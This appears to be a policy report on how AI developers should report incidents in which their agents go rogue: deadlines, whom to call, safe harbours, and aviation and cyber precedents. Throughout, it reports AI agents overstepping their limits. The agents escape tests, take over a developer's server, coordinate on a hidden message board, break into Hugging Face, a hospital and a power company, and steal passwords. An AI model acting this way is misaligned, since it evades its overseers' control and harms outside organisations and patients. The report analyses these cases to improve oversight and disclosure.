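The agent had also been inside both organisations for 55 hours before anyone noticed. No deadline in the table was running during that time.

#### If somebody is hurt

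Suppose the hospital's records are offline, so doctors can't see a patient's allergies and give a drug that injures the patient. The developer's loss of control of a model has then injured someone, so the event probably becomes a critical safety incident under US state law, if an injury in France counts.

New York's 72 hours would then end on Sunday 7 March at 15:00, counting from the confirmation on Thursday and assuming the developer learned of the injury by then. California's 15 days would end on 19 March. If other patients were in imminent danger, the developer would have to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, by 15:00 on Friday 5 March.

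An injury would therefore add three dates, all after the developer had confirmed the cause. It would not speed up the Wednesday morning call telling the hospital which passwords the agent had stolen, even though that call might have prevented the injury.

### The order of calls

A developer that waited for these deadlines could comply with the law and still leave both victims guessing for days. In the example, it could make the important calls on Wednesday morning:

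1. **The cloud provider and the victims.** The provider can cut the agent's outgoing traffic. The developer can look up who owns the unfamiliar addresses and phone the hospital and the power company before it knows what the agent did there.
2. **CISA and CERT-FR.** Both have staff on duty and can reach the victims if the developer gets no answer. CISA can also use a subpoena in some cases to find out who runs a vulnerable system when the only clue is an internet address.
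3. **The FBI.** A quick call may keep investigators from spending the day looking for a human attacker, and they can ask for evidence to be preserved in France.
4. **The Super Intelligence Force.** It can bring in other US agencies and settle disagreements between them.
5. **The EU AI Office, and state offices if the law requires it.** They need an accurate report more than an instant one.

One person can call the victims and cyber agencies while another calls officials in Washington, so the task force could hear within the first hour even if the White House is fourth on the list. That speed matters because White House leaders have demanded immediate disclosure. The order matters most when only one person is awake, because that person should not spend the hour briefing officials who will then have to phone CISA themselves.

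The main drawback of calling this early is that the developer may alarm a hospital over strange traffic that turns out to be an ordinary software update. But a short call asking the hospital to check one address takes only a few minutes, and the developer can say that it has not confirmed anything. Calls to five government offices are harder to take back, which is a reason to call the victims and the cyber agencies first, and the regulators when there is more to tell them.

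### One central contact or several?

In the example, reports go to at least seven organisations in Washington, Paris and Brussels, and none is certain to receive all three accounts. CISA knows about a power company, CERT-FR knows about a hospital, and the White House may know about an agent. If CISA and CERT-FR compared the internet addresses in their reports, they could see that both attacks came from the same cloud provider and ask the provider to contact its customer. They could do this on Thursday morning, before the developer had finished its own investigation.

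A central contact would make that match more likely, and a tired engineer would have to remember only one number. But a single office can become overloaded, and a message may lose important details as officials pass it along. A central office that answers to political leaders might also delay a warning that embarrasses a favoured company, or publicise one that embarrasses a rival.

Several specialised contacts avoid these problems and have the right skills. An engineer at a power company gets better help from someone who understands control rooms than from a general AI office. But this arrangement works only if the caller knows which agency handles what and the agencies regularly share what they hear.

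The United States already combines the two approaches for oil and chemical spills, where the company makes one federal call and specialists handle the response. A company that causes a large spill must immediately call the National Response Center, which the Coast Guard staffs around the clock. The center passes the details to the federal official responsible for that area, who may come from the Coast Guard or the Environmental Protection Agency.

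Even that system is less centralised than it sounds, because federal law separately requires companies to notify state and local emergency bodies of many chemical releases. It also can't help until someone notices the spill. When an Enbridge oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, the company took more than 17 hours to recognise the leak. AI developers are also slow to notice incidents, and often take much longer.

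A similar desk for AI incidents would take a first report by phone, give it a number and forward it to the agencies that need it. It would also keep a list of night contacts at AI developers and cloud providers, so that CISA or a foreign cyber team could find the owner of a runaway agent. The contact list may be the most valuable part, because the victims in most of the 2026 cases did not know whom to call.

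CISA is the natural host for the desk because it already has people on duty and hears from infrastructure operators. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that calls on the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. That would strengthen CISA's ties to developers, but protecting models from attackers would not be enough in an incident where the model itself may be the attacker.

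The main argument against CISA is its shortage of staff. The Super Intelligence Force has better access to the president and to the heads of AI companies, and Michael's process may well send reports there first. That might not do much harm if the task force forwards each report to CISA within minutes, at any hour. The task force's four leaders all have other full-time jobs, so it would need other people on duty around the clock to forward the reports.

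## Why do companies report late, and would legal protection help?

A night desk for AI incidents works only if companies call it. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal by 12 August 2026, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI did not email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, because it wanted to finish its own investigation first.

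Several proposals would encourage earlier reporting through a safe harbour, a rule that shields those who report early from some legal consequences of what they report. How much this would help depends on why companies wait.

### Reasons to wait

The first facts are often wrong, as Anthropic found in July. That is a poor reason to wait a month before telling a government that a model has been inside its server, because the first message can leave out the cause.

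Lawsuits are a more serious worry. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer argues that such a report could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. For example, OpenAI's technical report records that on-call staff found the agents' message board on 27 June and advised that the test could continue. Other developers can learn a lot from that disclosure, but a lawyer suing OpenAI for negligence would probably use it as key evidence.

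But Hoefer's argument applies mostly to full accounts of an incident. A warning such as "our agent has your password, please change it" reveals almost nothing about who knew what, so fear of lawsuits is a weaker excuse for delaying it than for delaying an explanation.

Prosecution is less of a threat than it sounds. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US hacking law requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when AI agents acted by themselves. A company could still face a civil suit for negligence, which doesn't require proof of intent.

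Companies may also fear for their share price. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. In the month the news came out, share values fell by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks and 3.6% for withheld ones. The researchers think companies withhold the more severe attacks, which would have lowered share values more even if the companies had disclosed them.

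Competition also discourages disclosure. A report can reveal what an unreleased model can do, and the company that searches its logs most thoroughly may look like the most dangerous one. But Sean McGregor, who started a public database of AI incidents, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without government statistics, people will blame responsible companies for the harm done by the least responsible one. That is a good argument for requiring every company to report, but it gives no company a reason to report first.

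Finally, a public report may describe a security flaw before anyone has repaired it. This is the best reason for delay, but it only justifies delaying publication. OpenAI told JFrog privately about the flaw in JFrog's software on 6 July, which put nobody at risk.

### What waiting can cost

People affected by an incident can't protect themselves until they know about it, and a company that hides it may be punished more severely than one that reports it. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements while a federal regulator was investigating an earlier breach. Uber later paid US states $148 million to settle the matter. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the regulator and concealing a crime, though few cases end this way.

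Some laws also reward companies for being open. When European data protection authorities set a fine, they must consider how they learned of the violation, including whether the company reported it.

AI companies have had less encouragement to report. When Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House replied with a list of demands. OpenAI's notice to the EU brought more questions and possibly a formal case. A cautious lawyer could conclude from both responses that reporting creates problems for the company.

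The Australian incident is evidence for the other side. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had read patient records, so the damage seems to have been small, but the late notice became a scandal of its own. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, went before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, where the company conceded that it had botched the handling, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The incident led to a government taskforce and strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027. Some of this would have happened anyway, because it was the first incident of its kind in the country.

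The government was also slow. Information Age reports that the agency's security team found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, Zaheed Kara of GovAI recommended seven changes to US state and EU reporting rules. The table lists each change with a 2026 case it might have affected and an obvious difficulty.

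| Recommendation | Case from 2026 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | An OpenAI agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May | Separating near misses from routine test behaviour |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI's test of an unreleased prototype | Reports may reveal trade secrets |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI set the scope of METR's review | Few outsiders have the skills |
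| Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent is whose | Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it | Agents using stolen credentials may carry no label |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | A rebuilt server lost the agents' message board | Storage costs and users' privacy |
| Pilot safe harbours | OpenAI's month of silence towards Australia | Protection may excuse negligence |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Several developers had models escape from Irregular's tests | Attackers can read shared lessons too |

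#### Near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The US agencies' October guidance opened voluntary channels for reporting near misses to NIST, NSA and CISA. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make some reports mandatory. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four triggers for a mandatory report do not require any harm to have occurred.

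Reports of near misses are also the easiest to protect, because nobody has been hurt and legal protection therefore denies no one compensation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering liability protection, or "good faith" credit with regulators, to companies that disclose near misses. That seems a better incentive than a penalty for not reporting, since officials will rarely discover a near miss that a company has kept to itself.

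#### Preserving data

Sidhu and colleagues divide the evidence investigators need into two kinds. Technical records cover what users asked, what agents did and any changes to their tasks or permissions. Organisational records cover who approved a change, which safeguards were supposed to be in place and how staff passed on concerns. OpenAI's July incident needed both, because the logs could show agents taking over a server but not why the leaders allowed a restart.

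Companies have a legal reason to keep fewer records. US courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but a company that never recorded the evidence has usually broken no rule. A law that lists which records to keep, and for how long, would remove that reason. It would also have to limit how long developers keep users' conversations, because stored conversations are a privacy risk.

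#### Independent investigation

METR's investigators added to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, but only within the limits OpenAI set. Kara wants independent investigations to be mandatory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

The National Transportation Safety Board is a useful model from aviation. It investigates accidents independently of the regulator and can demand evidence. US law bars the use of its final reports in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers may still use the facts its investigators gather. This helps the board state a probable cause frankly without deciding who has to pay. An AI equivalent would need access to unreleased models and people who know how to study them, but most of those people work for the companies it would investigate.

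#### A trial of safe harbours

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already proposed in 2024 that regulation protect developers from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. Kara recommends pilots, which is sensible given how little anyone knows about the effect of such protection. A pilot could protect one type of report for two years and measure how long companies took to send it after detecting an incident. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the results might reflect one company's change of policy more than the legal protection.

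### Two systems that already protect reporters

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of the TWA crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting reports in 1975 and had NASA take over collecting them in 1976, because it expected pilots to be more open with an organisation that could not punish them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 instead protects companies that share information about cyber threats.

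| | Aviation system | 2015 cyber law |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA | Federal agencies and other companies |
| Who gets protection | Individuals such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers | Companies and other organisations |
| What it protects | The reporter's identity; the FAA also waives penalties for inadvertent violations reported within 10 days | The act of sharing, through limits on lawsuits, public records requests, loss of legal privilege and regulators' use |
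| What it excludes | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, repeat offenders | Information outside the legal definitions, and the company's liability for the incident itself |

TinyFish's newsletter *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* describes the aviation exclusions. The law firm Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* and Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* summarize the cyber protections.

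#### Aviation

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using the system. Another radio call drowned out part of an instruction, so Accascina heard "cleared" instead of "remain clear" and flew briefly into controlled airspace. The mistake caused no harm, but on a busier day it could have killed somebody. Accascina reported it because NASA would protect the reporter's identity and had no interest in assigning blame.

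Pilots evidently trust the system. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and now receives several thousand. According to TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, the system has never exposed a reporter's identity. The growth doesn't show how much of the reporting is due to the waiver, since air traffic also grew and filing became easier. A count of voluntary reports also can't show how much safer flying became.

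The protection is limited. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it gives up the fine or suspension but can still record the violation against the pilot.

#### The 2015 cyber law

The law covers "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's methods or a flaw in a program, and measures to defend against them. In July 2026, OpenAI could probably have used it to share the address of the agents' storage account and the details of the JFrog flaw without being sued for sharing them. Hugging Face could still have sued over the break-in, and an explanation of why staff let the test continue is not a threat indicator. The law therefore protects much of what belongs in an early warning but little of the candid account that worries Hoefer.

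The law's effect on reporting is hard to establish. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the government's main automated channel had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency stopped contributing. The law's protections were in place throughout, so they are evidently not enough to keep a channel in heavy use. But companies also share information about threats directly with one another, and the figures don't include those exchanges.

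Companies can't be sure the protections will last. The law lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*). Congress has since extended it for a few months at a time, most recently to 11 December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that short renewals make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law.

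Business groups want to extend the cyber threat-sharing law to 2035 through the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)), so the dispute has little to do with whether the law works.

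#### An AI version without the immunity

In August 2026, a group of technology companies proposed SAFE, a confidential exchange for AI incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as a precedent. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the coalition behind SAFE has more than 120 members, including Nvidia and Cisco, and participants would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records.

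Under the draft timetable, a company would notify the affected organisation immediately and exposed customers within 72 hours, send a confidential report within four business days, and publish preliminary findings within 30 days.

The draft's main weakness is legal, because it states that regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights. TinyFish points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could therefore demand the records a company preserves for the exchange. A private alliance can't fix this, because only lawmakers can restrict what courts and regulators may use. Accascina objects that SAFE has no public body in NASA's role.

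### Would protection work for AI developers?

The first problem with applying NASA's approach to AI companies is that removing names often wouldn't make a report anonymous. When NASA removes a pilot's name, any of hundreds of thousands of pilots might have written the report. If a report describes 700 agents attacking a platform that hosts models, readers could identify OpenAI even with its name deleted. An AI scheme would have to restrict what officials and courts can do with a report and rely less on hiding who sent it. It could publish lessons months later, combined with other cases.

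Reports can also create security risks. The 23 experts consulted for *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warned that incident reports about AI agents could leak sensitive information, and that attackers might target the reporting process. A sensible precaution would be to send the victim and the cyber agency a short notice with whatever they need to defend themselves, and to show only a small group of cleared specialists how the attack worked. Accascina would keep individual reports confidential but make the lessons public by default, and would not let the company alone judge what is safe to publish. That last condition matters because a company can easily mistake embarrassing information for dangerous information.

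The most difficult objection is that protection may excuse negligence. A reader replying to Accascina doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of escapes. Protection has gone wrong in aviation. The FAA also runs a programme that lets airlines avoid fines if they promptly disclose and correct a violation. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines used it to disclose that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them for more than 1,400 flights, with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

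Southwest's disclosure was supposed to come with an immediate fix, and the supervisor didn't enforce that condition. This suggests protecting the report but not the conduct. A court could not use the report itself as evidence, but a victim could still sue and rely on logs, emails and witnesses. The protection would apply only if the company:

- reported within a fixed time after detection;
- warned the identifiable victims first;
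- preserved the underlying records;
- stopped the activity until it was safe to resume.

Under such a rule, OpenAI could have reported the takeover of its own server on 5 July without giving anyone an admission to use against it. It would have lost that protection with the restart on 7 July. If its agents had then attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had every claim it has now.

Even a well-drafted rule protects a company only partially, because investigators can use its report to find the same facts in the logs. Lawmakers could prohibit that too, but it is better to accept partial protection than to exclude so much evidence that a negligent company might escape liability altogether.

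For the same reason, a safe harbour can't replace a duty to report, though it may make reports more honest. A duty can get companies to report on time. The Institute for Law & AI defends mandatory reporting because companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events and know far more about the technology than governments do. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports, much as aviation does.

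Protection might also encourage companies to look for incidents, which matters because most of the delay in the 2026 cases came before anyone noticed the incident. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long reduced or waived penalties for companies that find violations through their own audits, disclose them within 21 days and correct them. Under a similar policy, AI developers that search their old logs would at least not be punished for doing so.

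### When staff want to report and the company does not

Employees can sometimes supply information their company withholds. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. According to GovAI, however, the public learned about the 2026 cases from independent researchers, victims, government testers and the AI companies' announcements. Some staff did speak to journalists anonymously.

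California's SB 53 has the most specific US protection for employees who raise concerns. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

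The law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who found the agents' message board might not qualify. Even a safety researcher might struggle to show on 27 June that odd messages between agents threatened more than 50 lives or a billion dollars in damage. The law also does not protect somebody who phones the victim directly.

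California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it applies to reports of suspected legal violations, and letting a strange test continue may not break the law. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted that reckless conduct may break no existing law and suggested that the state consider protecting good-faith reports of risks more broadly.

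The EU's rules cover more people. Since 2 August 2026, its whistleblower directive has protected workers, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs an anonymous online reporting channel. But an engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to enforce those rights against an American employer. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. If Anthropic goes public, federal law will also protect its staff when they report suspected securities fraud, which could include misleading investors about an incident.

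A confidential channel for individuals, run by a body with no power to punish, would be closer to NASA's system than any of the schemes for companies. Reports would also be easier to keep anonymous, because frontier developers employ thousands of people. The channel would work less well for the most sensitive projects. OpenAI's research prototype had few users, so a detailed report about it could identify its author even if it gave no name.
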